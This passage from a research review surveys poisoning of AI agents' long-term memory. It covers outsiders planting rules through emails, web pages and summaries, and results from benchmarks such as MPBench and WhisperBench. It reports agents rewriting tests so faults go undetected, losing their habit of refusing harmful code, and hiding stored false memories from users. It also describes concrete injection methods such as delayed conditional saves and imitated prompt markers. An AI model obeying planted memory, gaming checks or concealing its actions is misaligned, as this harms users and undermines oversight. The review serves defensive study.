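In another of their experiments, nearly all the harm came through the agents' own notes. Agents first spent ten sessions updating outdated tests for correct code. They then worked on code in which a security safeguard or similar protection was broken and a correct test caught the fault. In 82.3% of episodes with its own notes, Claude Sonnet 5 altered the test so that it no longer detected the fault, compared with 0.8% with transcripts and 3.2% with no memory.

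Liang and colleagues chose their scenarios to expose harm, and their software loaded every note regardless of the task. A system that retrieves rules by condition might keep a clean-up note out of a payment task if the condition is accurate. Vahdat and Vaezipoor included a scenario in which a correction should not carry over to the new case. The agent handled it perfectly with no memory and with their final system, but scored zero with three of their four simpler systems.

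Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, found that broad lessons did more damage than specific ones, and that narrowing a harmful lesson could often preserve its benefit. They propose testing each candidate rule before storing it. The software temporarily applies the rule to tasks it should help, tasks chosen to expose overgeneralisation, and tasks the agent already solves. It stores the rule only if the average gain on the first set meets a set minimum, and the failure rate on the second and the average loss on the third stay within set limits. Of the rules that passed, 3.6% still proved harmful.

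### Losing the habit of refusing

Learned rules can weaken safe behaviour that seems unrelated to them. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of ordinary software problems and distil strategies from its attempts. Before it had any strategies, the agent refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

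The model's parameters had not changed, so the added text must have caused the drop. But the comparison is between a full memory and an empty one, so it does not show whether the rules mattered. A long passage about solving coding problems might have had a similar effect without them. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently raised refusals to 66.9% and lowered the success of harmful requests to 13.1%, but the agent remained far less safe than it was at the start.

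Procedures that agents store as code can also be unsafe, even if no outsider has poisoned them. In 25 further cases, the researchers had agents write a tool for a harmless job and then gave them a similar job with a hidden danger, such as unpacking an archive designed to overwrite system files. Across eight models, the agents handled 65.5% of these second jobs unsafely. Sometimes the tool was flawed, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the checks the new job required.

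### What a ban would cost

A total ban would let agents keep facts and records but no behavioural guidance written at runtime. Pham and colleagues provide the best estimate of how much success agents would lose without the rules they draw from their own work. Across two memory systems, three open models and three benchmarks, average success was 54.1% with no playbook and 55.5% with the whole playbook. A ban would therefore lower the success rate of an agent that uses everything it writes by only 1.4 percentage points on average.

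Results varied widely around that average. One playbook raised success on household tasks from 74.9% to 97.5%, while another lowered success on AppWorld by 69.6 points. In one AppWorld setting, the score without a playbook was 78.4%. Running the same procedure on the same training tasks in three different orders produced playbooks that led to scores of 82.5%, 58.9% and 30.0%. A developer with only one playbook cannot tell whether it helps or hurts without testing it.

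With testing, a ban becomes expensive. Pham and colleagues divided each playbook into eight blocks of related lessons and included each block in practice tasks with probability ½. If *y* is the success score and *z*ⱼ is 1 when block *j* is present and 0 otherwise, the block's average effect is

θⱼ = E[*y* | *z*ⱼ = 1] − E[*y* | *z*ⱼ = 0].

One method keeps the playbook blocks with positive estimated effects, then uses fresh practice tasks to choose among these shortened playbooks, the whole ones and no playbook. Its average success rate was 66.9%, 12.8 points above using no playbook. Most of the gain came from choosing well, since a second method that chose only among whole playbooks and no playbook reached 66.4%. Both methods need practice tasks with checkable outcomes, which the owner of a personal assistant is unlikely to have.

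People could write some of the missing guidance. In *SkillsBench* (2026), skills curated by people raised the success of three coding agents by 18.2 to 24.8 points, while skills the agents wrote themselves lowered it by 8.1 to 11.5 points. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) reports a similar contrast for financial tasks, where curated skills raised the average score from 0.366 to 0.528 and self-written ones made no significant difference. But the agents in *SkillsBench* wrote their skills before attempting the tasks, so the result is weak evidence about lessons from experience. Writing the testing lesson for this company required knowing how its deployments fail.

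The biggest loss would probably be users' corrections. The gap between no memory and learned rules in Vahdat and Vaezipoor's benchmark roughly indicates how often people would have to repeat themselves. An owner could copy each correction into the operating instructions by hand, much as locked files would require, but this takes time, and many users of a shared agent can't access those files.

A ban would also leave much of the harm in place. Transcripts led agents to act unsafely in Liang and colleagues' experiments, as did case histories in Shao and colleagues', though neither contained distilled rules. False facts can also do damage. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes a tower-building agent whose memory contained the false claim that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them, along with advice to throw them instead. Its towers grew taller when the researchers erased this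 belief. Deleting only the advice would have left the false claim in memory. A ban limited to commands would also not cover the note about the user who "does not want to be asked".

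## How an outsider's text becomes a stored rule

The agents that learned to grant unreasonable refunds or to stop asking for confirmation drew those lessons from their own work, without being attacked. An outsider can try to give an agent a similar rule through the same process, by putting text where the agent will read it and relying on the agent to save it to memory.

Dash and colleagues assume an attacker who can write a web page, document or email that the agent will come across in its work. The attacker can't read or edit the agent's memory, change its system prompt or send messages as its user, and doesn't know which model the agent runs on. Dash and colleagues leave out agents that share one memory among several users, which are probably more exposed. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called MINJA, in which someone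 with ordinary access to an agent plants harmful records just by sending it queries.

### Four write channels

Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which text enters long-term memory. They describe each channel by its trigger (the event that starts the write) and its write authority (whatever determines the entry's content). The refund habit ("Refund batches are normally processed without confirmation") could reach the company's agent through any of the four. Suppose an outsider can send the agent an email that looks like a supplier's.

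The most direct channel is an explicit request to remember something. The agent saves what the request specifies without further judgement. Developers built this channel for users, but an agent may obey the same request when it appears in an email. The email's sender then triggers the entry and chooses its content.

Many agents also have a standing instruction in the system prompt to save whatever seems relevant or useful. Anything such an agent reads can trigger a write if the model judges that it qualifies, so an outsider doesn't need to include a command. If an outsider's email mentions in passing how the company normally handles refund batches, the model may save the claim because it looks like a business fact worth keeping.

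Consolidation is triggered by an event in the software, such as the context window filling up or a session ending. The stored content depends on the summarising prompt and what the model treats as important. Models tend to treat repetition as a sign of importance, so the outsider can state the habit several times, in different words, across a long attachment. A long attachment also fills the context window, which triggers the summary while the attachment is still in context.

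The last channel turns a finished task into a skill. The trigger can be a new workflow, a recovery from an error, a correction by the user or simply success. The agent decides the steps are worth reusing and writes them up. If the email led the agent to skip confirmation during one refund run, the resulting skill will leave out confirmation.

Dash and colleagues call the explicit request a direct write and the other three inferred writes. Each channel *i* has a decision function φᵢ that maps the current context to 1 (write) or 0 (don't write). For explicit requests, φ equals 1 as soon as the context contains an instruction to save something. In the inferred channels, φ depends on whether the model judges the text useful or important, and a well-chosen lie can pass that test. An explicit request, a standing policy and consolidation can all leave the same sentence in an agent's notes, though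 consolidation tends to remove any sign of where it came from. The fourth channel produces a skill file instead.

### Missing checks

Dash and colleagues trace these attacks to two weaknesses in the model, two in the prompts and five in the surrounding software. The model confuses instructions with data and loses track of sources, and they regard both weaknesses as inherent.

The weaknesses in the prompts look easier to fix. A policy to save "relevant" or "important" information, like the one in the version of OpenClaw the researchers examined, gives the agent no boundary to enforce. Summarising prompts typically include no instruction to treat a stranger's web page differently from the user's own words.

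The most serious weakness is probably that the software writes whatever the model decides to save without inspecting it, so one wrong judgement by the model is enough to store an outsider's text. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, which compares OpenClaw and its relatives with an operating system. An operating system can restrict who may change a file and verify that nobody has tampered with it, but they found neither protection on the agents' memory files. OpenClaw's newer check on origin doesn't fill this gap because it applies only at loading.

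Skills have the same gap, and the consequences are worse because the agent carries out a skill step by step. Hermes also revises its skills after using them. Dash and colleagues point out that this process treats every step that ran without an error as validated, including any that an attacker planted. Later revisions build on the planted step, and other steps may come to depend on its output. A refund skill without a confirmation step would be treated as validated, since sending money without asking produces no error.

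This account of self-reinforcing skills is inferred from how Hermes works, not measured. Lin and colleagues cite a study by Shang and others that supports part of it. Agents in that study repeatedly distilled new skills from work they had done with old ones. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, because skills derived from them remained. Removing the derived skills too recovered more, though not all. An owner who deletes one poisoned skill may therefore still have its effects elsewhere in memory.

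### MPBench

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, to measure how often such attacks work. It contains 600 cases for each of five attack classes and 240 for attacks on skills, 3,240 in total. The cases cover seven kinds of work, including email, calendars, web browsing and running scripts. A language model generated them from templates.

In each case, a user gives the agent an ordinary task with material that contains the attacker's text. After the session ends, a separate judging model checks the agent's memory for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. A new session then begins with a related request, and the judging model decides whether the agent's response reflects the planted entry. The two agents tested, OpenClaw and Hermes, both ran on GPT-OSS-120B with their default settings.

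An attacker can use an explicit command to tell the agent to save something, or a conditional command to have it do so once the user gives a common reply such as "yes". Attacks on consolidation repeat a claim in different forms. False facts are plain statements, and false precedents are invented records of successful past tasks. Planted skill steps are actions that the attacker gets into a task that the agent then writes up as a skill. This last class applies only to Hermes, because OpenClaw had no automatic process for creating skills, although its template contained an invitation for the agent to update them.

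Dash and colleagues abbreviate the write success rate as "ASR", which is easy to misread because other researchers use those letters for the success rate of the whole attack. Suppose an attacker makes *N* attempts, *N*′ of them leave the attacker's content in memory, and *K* of those later change what the agent does. Dash and colleagues report the write success rate, *N*′/*N*, and the activation rate, *K*/*N*′. Multiplying the two gives the success rate of the whole attack, *K*/*N*.

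For explicit commands, the calculation is 0.1825 × 0.4423 ≈ 8.1% on OpenClaw and 0.4267 × 0.8633 ≈ 36.8% on Hermes.

| Attack class | OpenClaw: write | OpenClaw: activation | OpenClaw: attack success | Hermes: write | Hermes: activation | Hermes: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25% | 44.23% | 8.1% | 42.67% | 86.33% | 36.8% |
| Conditional command | 67.89% | 13.79% | 9.4% | 76.00% | 92.76% | 70.5% |
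| Repetition before consolidation | 45.10% | 11.31% | 5.1% | 85.17% | 69.86% | 59.5% |
| False fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 0.5% | 64.50% | 42.12% | 27.2% |
| False precedent | 31.67% | 11.72% | 3.7% | 73.33% | 35.45% | 26.0% |
| Planted skill step | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% | 36.0% |

Either rate can mislead on its own. On OpenClaw, conditional commands entered memory almost four times as often as explicit ones, but the complete attack succeeded only slightly more often. Lin and colleagues give a similar example from another attack, InjecMEM, which succeeded in 76.6% of cases once the agent retrieved the poisoned entry but in only 35.6% overall. They also warn against comparing success rates across papers, since researchers count different things as success.

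### Why false facts worked on Hermes and not on OpenClaw

A false fact succeeded in 0.0833 × 0.0593 ≈ 0.5% of attempts on OpenClaw, or roughly three in 600 cases, and 0.6450 × 0.4212 ≈ 27% on Hermes. The ratio between the Hermes and OpenClaw rates was about 55, compared with less than 5 for explicit commands. Storing and acting on the false fact contributed about equally to this difference, since Hermes was seven to eight times as likely to store one and about seven times as likely to act on one it had stored.

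Dash and colleagues attribute the difference in memory writes to Hermes's more permissive policy on what to save. This policy matters most for false facts, because they contain no command and are saved only if the agent decides they are worth keeping. Hermes's small memory limit also makes it consolidate more often, which helps explain why repetition worked so well there.

The paper attributes the difference in activation between Hermes and OpenClaw to how they load memory. Hermes always has its memory in the system prompt, while the paper says OpenClaw reads memory only through search. But OpenClaw also loaded MEMORY.md automatically at the time. The explanation may still be broadly right if most of the planted entries ended up in daily notes, where OpenClaw saves material before compaction. Only 11.31% of the entries planted through consolidation later had an effect.

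MPBench ran every test on one model, so its figures of 8% and 37% can't be treated as fixed properties of the two agents. Niu and colleagues tested five models on OpenClaw with 60 attacks on its stored state, including memory entries planted through documents, malicious skills that wrote directly to memory, and changes to settings. Changing only the model moved the success rate from 10.0% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 78.3% with GPT-5.1-Codex.

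MPBench also simplifies how the text arrives. For email, Slack and web browsing, the test software placed the attacker's text beside the user's request, labelled it as external data and told the agent not to trust it. Agents in ordinary use may get a weaker warning or none, which would tend to make the attacks succeed more often. On the other hand, MPBench doesn't check whether the user would have noticed the agent writing to its memory.

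### MemGhost

The attack texts in MPBench are not tuned to get past a particular kind of agent. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested what a better-prepared attacker could do with a single email. They trained a small language model, MemGhost, to write such emails. Given a false memory to plant, MemGhost writes one message, with no feedback from the victim and no second attempt.

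The training happens beforehand, against a stand-in agent with a simulated mailbox, memory files and tools. The attacker can watch everything this agent does. After each trial, another model scores how well the false memory got into the files and whether the agent's visible reply gave it away. The two scores are multiplied, but early in training an email that the agent stores and also mentions still gets a little credit. An email that leaves nothing in memory scores zero. An entry in a file that loads every session earns five times as much credit as an entry in a note that the agent has to search for.

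The researchers also built WhisperBench, a benchmark of 108 false memories about matters such as health, money and computer security. They used 52 for training and 56 for testing. The agent collects its mail from a real mail server, where the hostile email sits among harmless ones. An attack counts as successful only if the agent stores the false memory, its reply to the user gives no sign of this, and the memory affects its behaviour in a later session.

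| Agent and model | Scheduled background run | User asks for an inbox check | User also asks what the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
| Agent built on the Claude Code SDK, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% | 23.2% |

The agents still stored false memories in the tests behind the low figures in the last column. When the user asked OpenClaw to report its actions, it saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, and the memory affected later behaviour in 48.2%. Nearly all of these attacks counted as failures because the agent's report revealed them. The user still has to read the report, recognise the problem and delete the entry. The attack works best during scheduled runs, when no user is present to ask for a report.

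The researchers wrote five cruder kinds of email by hand, which openly told the agent to save something and keep quiet about it. None of them got anything into memory with GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6, so a developer who tested only obvious commands would have concluded that both agents were safe.

The way the benchmark's cases were selected inflates its activation rates. The researchers started with 200 candidate cases, placed each false memory directly into OpenClaw's files, and kept only the cases that made GPT-5.4 misbehave. This selection doesn't inflate the write success rates, which were 96.4% for GPT-5.4 and 73.2% for Sonnet 4.6 in background runs. The test also begins with the email already in the inbox, so it leaves out spam filters, and it doesn't follow the entries through weeks of further consolidation.

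The large gap between OpenClaw and Hermes in MPBench almost disappears here. With GPT-5.4 in background runs, the emails succeeded in 82.1% of cases on Hermes, slightly less than on OpenClaw. One likely reason is that MemGhost learned to target files that always load, which avoids OpenClaw's search step. But this can't be the whole reason, because the success rate was 85.7% on each agent when the researchers replaced both agents' memory files with Mem0, a store that the agent has to search. OpenClaw's low figures in MPBench were probably due partly to its design and partly to the weaker attack texts and the different model.

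An agent's talkativeness also affects whether the attack succeeds. With the MiniMax-M2.5 model, the agent stored the false memory in 98.2% of user-requested inbox checks, but the complete attack succeeded in only 21.4%, because the model kept revealing its reasoning in its replies. Developers usually regard this talkativeness as a fault, and Zhang and colleagues expect stealthy attacks to become harder to notice as agents get better at working quietly.

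### Demonstrations in commercial products

Researchers have shown that outsiders' text can get into the memory of widely used products. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, a February 2025 blog post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes one such attack on Google's Gemini. The assistant generally declined to use sensitive tools, including its memory, while it was processing untrusted material. Rehberger got around this protection by delaying the request. A document caused Gemini to end its summary with an instruction to save certain details if the user replied with a word such as "yes", followed by an offer to say more about the topic. When the user accepted, Gemini treated the save as the user's own request. It recorded that Rehberger was 102 years old and thought the earth was flat.

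This is the conditional command from MPBench. OpenClaw stored conditional commands much more often than explicit ones, perhaps because the final trigger comes from the user, even though the user is agreeing to something else.

Google rated the problem low in both likelihood and impact. That seems fair for a chatbot, because the user has to open a hostile document and continue the conversation, and Gemini shows a notice when it saves a memory. An agent that reads email unattended has neither safeguard.

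Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack through consolidation in October 2025. The group built a travel-booking assistant with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for creating agents. Bedrock has a model summarise the conversation at the end of each session and adds the summary to the agent's system instructions in later sessions. Developers can keep these summaries for up to a year.

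The victim gave the assistant a link to a web page containing hidden text. The text imitated the markers that separate the conversation from the instructions in the summarising prompt, so the summarising model treated part of the page as its own instructions. It copied the attacker's text into the summary under an invented heading. The assistant behaved normally during that first session because the text was meant for the summary rather than the conversation. When the victim returned days later to book another trip, the assistant made the booking and also sent the details to the attacker's server.

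Unit 42 reports a single demonstration, with Bedrock's protective filters off, and gives no success rate. Amazon replied that turning the filters on is an easy remedy, and Unit 42 agrees that they stop this particular attack. Unit 42 doesn't consider the attack a flaw in Bedrock, since any agent that summarises untrusted text has the same problem.

In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler of Cisco describes MemoryTrap, a similar method for compromising the memory of the coding agent Claude Code. It let an attacker influence the agent's stored memory and other text that the agent trusted as instructions. The weakness has since been fixed.

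### Use outside the laboratory

The clearest evidence of real use comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that some websites had "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asked for a summary, but it also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 such prompts in links in email traffic. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and, in one case, computer security. Free software for adding these buttons was marketed as a way to gain visibility in AI answers.

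Every case involved a real business, and Microsoft says none were hackers or scammers. A planted recommendation can still do harm. In Microsoft's hypothetical example, a finance chief commits millions to a supplier on an assistant's advice, having forgotten clicking a button on the supplier's blog weeks earlier. An assistant that trusts a whole website may also trust whatever strangers post in the site's comments.

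Microsoft counted attempts but didn't report how many assistants stored the text. How well the attempts worked varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in Microsoft's assistant, Copilot.

These buttons also use a route that Dash and colleagues exclude from their study. The company's text arrives as a message from the user, because the user's click submits it. An assistant that carefully separated its user's words from web content would still mistake this text for the user's words.

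There is much less evidence of criminal use. Researchers carried out the attacks on Gemini, Bedrock and Claude Code, and *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, November 2026) still presents memory poisoning as a technique that researchers are warning about. There is stronger evidence of a related method, in which attackers publish a malicious skill and wait for people to install it. Niu and colleagues cite counts of more than 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's official marketplace. Such a skill also gives the agent stored instructions from an outsider, but a person installs them rather than the agent writing them itself.

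A low number of reported crimes would be only moderate evidence that few have happened. A successful attack leaves an ordinary-looking sentence in a file that most owners never open, and the harm may come weeks after the email or web page that caused it. Investigators who find an unauthorised refund might blame a careless agent and never look for the entry that made the refund seem routine to the agent.

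## The argument for making instructions harder to write than facts

An entry that makes an unauthorised refund look routine can stay in an agent's memory for weeks. Banning all learned guidance would prevent some of these entries at a high cost, so a developer might instead make some kinds of entry harder to write than others. The agent could record the staging server's restart time whenever it liked, for example, but would need the owner's approval to store a new rule about refunds. The argument for this policy has four premises:

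1. Stored guidance affects more later decisions than a single fact does.
2. Models cannot reliably tell whose instruction they are reading.
3. Outsiders can influence what an agent writes to memory.
4. People rarely have a legitimate reason to change an agent's instructions, so friction there is cheap.

Therefore, instructions should face stricter write control than facts.

The conclusion compares instructions with facts, so at least one premise has to separate them. Suppose an agent makes *g* legitimate writes of some type each month, and checking each one costs the owner *c*. Attackers make *m* attempts to plant an entry of that type, the check stops a share *d* of them, and each attempt would otherwise do harm *H* on average. The check is worthwhile if

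*m* × *d* × *H* > *g* × *c*.

Source confusion and outside influence explain why attackers try and why the model can't do the checking itself, but both apply to false facts as much as to false rules. The reason for treating instructions more strictly must be either that guidance affects more of what the agent does, which would raise *H* for instructions, or that legitimate changes to them are rare, which would lower *g*.

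The argument depends on facts being less dangerous than rules, as well as more common. If the agent proposes two rules and 200 facts a month, and each takes a minute to check, the owner can check the rules in two minutes but would need more than three hours for the facts. But once the owner checks only rules, anyone who can do the same damage with a false fact will plant one instead, and checking the rules will achieve very little.

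### An early version

Sumers and colleagues made an early version of the argument in 2023. They called writing to procedural memory significantly riskier than writing to episodic or semantic memory because it "can easily introduce bugs or allow an agent to subvert its designers' intentions". Neither danger involves an outsider. This warning is a judgement, since they were proposing a framework for describing agents and did not measure the risk of writing to each kind of memory.

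Their procedural memory covers only the model's parameters and the agent's code and prompt templates. An agent can start with empty episodic and semantic memories, but the designer has to supply working procedures before it can do anything. A bad write to procedural memory can therefore break something the agent needs, whereas a bad note adds one error to a store that may hold thousands of notes. This is a good reason to be careful about changing code and prompt templates, but it doesn't automatically apply to a learned rule in a searchable notes file, which would count as semantic memory in their scheme.

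Sumers and colleagues also warned that letting agents change the procedures they use to learn or make decisions, though possible in theory, is risky for both functionality and alignment. They knew of no language agent that did this. OpenClaw now comes close, because AGENTS.md contains the agent's rules for using memory and the default template invites the agent to edit that file.

Dash and colleagues add the risk of an outsider writing to the agent's memory. They call procedural memory "a higher-impact write target" because it directly controls what the agent does, while other memories only inform its reasoning. Their benchmark provides some evidence on this point.

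### Whether guidance reaches further than facts

A rule that refunds need no confirmation applies to every refund, while most facts matter only when a task involves them. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker putting an invented policy into OpenClaw's memory. In a later session, the agent cited the policy to refuse a harmless request. This is one demonstration, and a false fact can also persist from session to session.

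In MPBench, planted instructions appear to have higher activation rates than false information. On Hermes, planted commands that reached memory changed later behaviour more than twice as often as false facts or false precedents. Explicit commands also had a clear lead on OpenClaw, but conditional commands did little better there than false precedents.

But the labels in MPBench describe the attacker's text, not the stored entry. In every attack class, the judging model checked whether the memory contained the behavioural directive the attacker wanted to plant, so the false facts all contained hidden directives. In one of Dash and colleagues' examples, a document describes re-entering a password at a certain web address as standard procedure. An explicit command, meanwhile, may leave only a plain statement of the user's preference in memory. MPBench thus compares open and disguised ways of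 planting guidance, and it includes no planted facts without a hidden directive, such as a restart time. It also tests each entry with one related request, so it measures how strongly an entry influences the agent when it is relevant, not how often it becomes relevant.

Wording might still give instructions extra force. Nakayashiki (2026) studied this in sixteen experiments in *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory*. In the basic setup, a model inherited six one-line memories and could check the original source of only one before acting. A field in the inherited memory specified which one to check first. In one version, the field gave the memory's identifier. In another, it asked for the memory whose record could invalidate a course the model was not currently planning to take, which picked out the same memory.

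Without any directive, six models checked the target memory in 1.7% of runs and usually checked the memory that supported their current plan instead. A directive using the identifier raised the target rate to 56.2%, and one using the criterion raised it to 91.2%. Among these models, Claude Opus 5 obeyed the identifier in none of 40 runs and the criterion in all 40, while three GPT-5.6 models obeyed both forms every time. On a second panel of nine other models, the criterion's advantage was only 7.2 percentage points (interval 0.0 to 14.4), which missed the threshold Nakayashiki had preregistered.

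Giving the criterion and the identifier together sometimes worked worse than giving the criterion alone. In one experiment, Opus 5 went from obeying in all 40 runs to obeying in none when the identifier followed the criterion in brackets, while GPT-5.6 Sol obeyed the combination every time. On 72 further scenarios written by models, the combination did worse than the criterion alone by 41.3 points on Opus 5 and 82.3 points on Claude Fable 5.1, but better on Claude Haiku 4.5.

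Nakayashiki draws narrow conclusions. In the main setup, the form of a directive changed which memory the models checked even when the target stayed the same, and the direction of the change depended on the model. Nakayashiki does not claim that any form improves decisions, or that a vaguer criterion would work as well. In a follow-up, the criterion moved Opus 5's final decision towards the up-to-date record and Fable 5.1's away from it.

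These experiments show that one line of inherited guidance can redirect nearly all of a model's choices of a particular kind. They also suggest that people probably can't judge a directive's effect from its wording, since the same few characters had opposite effects on different models. But Nakayashiki compared directives only with each other and with no directive, never with a fact. Neither these experiments nor MPBench counted how many later decisions an entry affects, so the premise about reach remains plausible but untested.

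### Whether models know who is speaking

*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) explains that the usual training teaches a language model to follow instructions through position, formatting and statistical patterns. The results vary widely between models. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a test that gave eight models conflicting instructions in the system prompt and the user's message. Some tended to follow the system prompt, some the user, and for others it made no difference where an instruction came from. The conflicts concerned formatting, word choice and style, so the models might behave differently when safety is at stake.

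McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, ran a larger test with 32 model configurations. On average, the models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of cases when a user's message conflicted with it. When the conflicting instruction was hidden in tool output, such as a web page or an email, they resisted it in only 69.6% of cases. Adding a detailed warning about prompt injection to the system prompt raised average resistance to hidden instructions from 63.4% to 76.2%. The effect varied widely between models. Grok 4.20's resistance rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Nova 2 Lite's rose only from 31.6% to 35.2%.

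One explanation is that models identify the speaker by style. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built classifiers that estimate, from a model's internal state, which role it assigns to a passage, such as user or tool. They trained the classifiers on identical web text wrapped in each role's markers, so only the markers differed. They then marked messages from real users as tool output. Across four models, the classifiers still rated these messages as 76% to 88% "user" on average and never more than 20% "tool".

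This confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the injected command looked least like user text to the model and 70% of the time when it looked most like it. An attacker could get the same effect without imitating anyone's style by adding a sentence that said the text came from the user.

Ye and colleagues' results suggest two problems with memory files, although they did not test them. Consolidation rewrites a stranger's claim in the agent's own words, which removes the stylistic clues to its source. And a note that the owner approved something is only text, so the agent may believe it even if the owner never gave approval.

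There is also a theoretical argument that no amount of training can fully solve the problem. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider a system that tries to tell from a model's internal representations whether text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

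*P* = ½(1 − *TV*),

where *TV* is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The error rate is therefore zero only if there is no overlap. The rest of the proof adds that untrusted text enters the same computation that decides what the model does, and that finite training cannot cover the unlimited ways of encoding a message.

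This rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that the error is large. If *TV* were 0.98, the system would be wrong only 1% of the time. Pant and colleagues also assume, rather than prove, that trusted and untrusted text overlap once the model has processed them in context.

The theorem does not apply to memory if a mechanism outside the model decides what gets written. But a policy that requires approval for instructions but not for facts needs a way to tell them apart, and if a model does that, the weakness returns. A mechanism that sorts writes by file or origin, or treats them all alike, avoids this.

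The premise about confusion holds for many models, but on existing tests it is close to false for the best ones. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every hidden instruction in McCauley and colleagues' tool-output tests, and GPT-5.4 resisted 97.2%. Ye and colleagues suspect high scores like these come from recognising familiar attacks, and cite work in which human testers routinely broke models with near-perfect scores.

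An agent that could tell instructions from data would still be vulnerable to false facts. When Wang and colleagues put poisoned entries directly into MEMORY.md, Opus 4.6 carried out the harmful action in 80% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 85%. This is probably because the user asks for the usual refund pass and the memory describes what is usual, so a model trained to put its user's instructions first has no conflict to resolve. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* describes a system that puts instructions and data in separate labelled blocks and trains the model to carry out only the instructions that the prompt explicitly calls. The refund habit would be correctly labelled as data in this system, but the model could still treat it as true.

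### How often instructions change

A single email planted false memories in most of the MemGhost trials, which is strong evidence that outsiders can influence an agent's memory. It is less certain that legitimate changes to instructions are rare. The best data on this come from coding projects, where developers keep rules for agents in files such as AGENTS.md.

*Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) reports that, of 155 AGENTS.md files, half had never changed, 23% had changed once, and only 6% had ten or more recorded changes. The format was new at the time, so many of the files had probably had little time to change. By contrast, *Agent READMEs* (2025) reports that developers actively maintain these and similar files and make substantive edits to the instructions. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a census of 22,854 popular code repositories,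 in which developers had edited four out of five sets of agent instructions after creating them.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A file that changes five times in a year is actively maintained, but approving five changes takes only a few minutes. The person approving them also knows the file. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) reports that the main author's average share of a file was 96.2% for AGENTS.md and 88.5% for GitHub Copilot's instruction files. A lock that stops the agent, but not the main author, from editing the file would hardly affect how most of these projects work.

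The delay before approval may be a bigger drawback than the approval itself. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites research in which developers said they changed rules mainly to correct the AI's errors, usually by adding a new prohibition. The code followed the rules more often after an update. So the agent may keep making a mistake until the owner approves the correction.

The coding data also cover only files that people maintain for a project. They don't measure how often a personal assistant picks up a preference, a correction or a lesson from a failed task. OpenClaw words each preference in USER.md as a command, so an assistant that is getting to know its owner could write several new directives in a day. Making instructions harder to write causes little inconvenience only if legitimate changes are rare. They are fairly rare for operating instructions but probably common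 for behavioural guidance as a whole.

### The OpenClaw experiments

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether facts are less dangerous than instructions. Security researchers wrote 12 scenarios by hand. In six, the agent could leak private material: login credentials, customer records, the owner's location, a passport scan, work emails or medical notes. In the other six, it could take an action that is hard to reverse, such as refunding every recent charge, cancelling subscriptions, ending a contract by email or deleting its own workspace. Messages went to the researchers' own addresses, and the payment service Stripe was in test mode.

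The researchers tested each model on 88 cases: 12 with no poisoning, 24 with poisoned knowledge, 26 with poisoned identity files and 26 with malicious skills. They ran each case five times and confirmed harm using outside evidence, such as an email arriving or Stripe's record of a refund.

| Poisoned part of memory | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
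| None | 26.7% | 36.7% | 25.0% | 10.0% | 24.6% |
| Knowledge | 89.2% | 83.3% | 80.8% | 44.2% | 74.4% |
| Identity | 85.4% | 75.4% | 63.1% | 33.1% | 64.3% |
| Capability | 88.5% | 71.5% | 57.7% | 55.4% | 68.3% |

The table gives attack success rates. The knowledge row understates the effect of MEMORY.md because in half of its cases the attacker made the false claim earlier in the same conversation instead of using the file, which was usually less effective. The published figures imply an average of about 79% for MEMORY.md alone.

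These rates also depend on whether the agent accepted the write. All four models accepted a somewhat larger share of attempted writes to MEMORY.md (75% to 100%) than to the identity files (65.4% to 96.2%), so they already made instructions slightly harder to write than facts without being told to. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to some models being less likely to change AGENTS.md.

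To separate the two steps, the researchers also loaded the poisoned content before the session began. The next table shows how often each model then carried out the harmful action.

| Poisoned content | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMORY.md | 98.3% | 100% | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Identity files | 93.1% | 91.5% | 76.2% | 60.8% |
| Text of a skill | 75.0% | 40.0% | 35.0% | 3.3% |
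| Script inside a skill | 100% | 98.6% | 77.1% | 100% |

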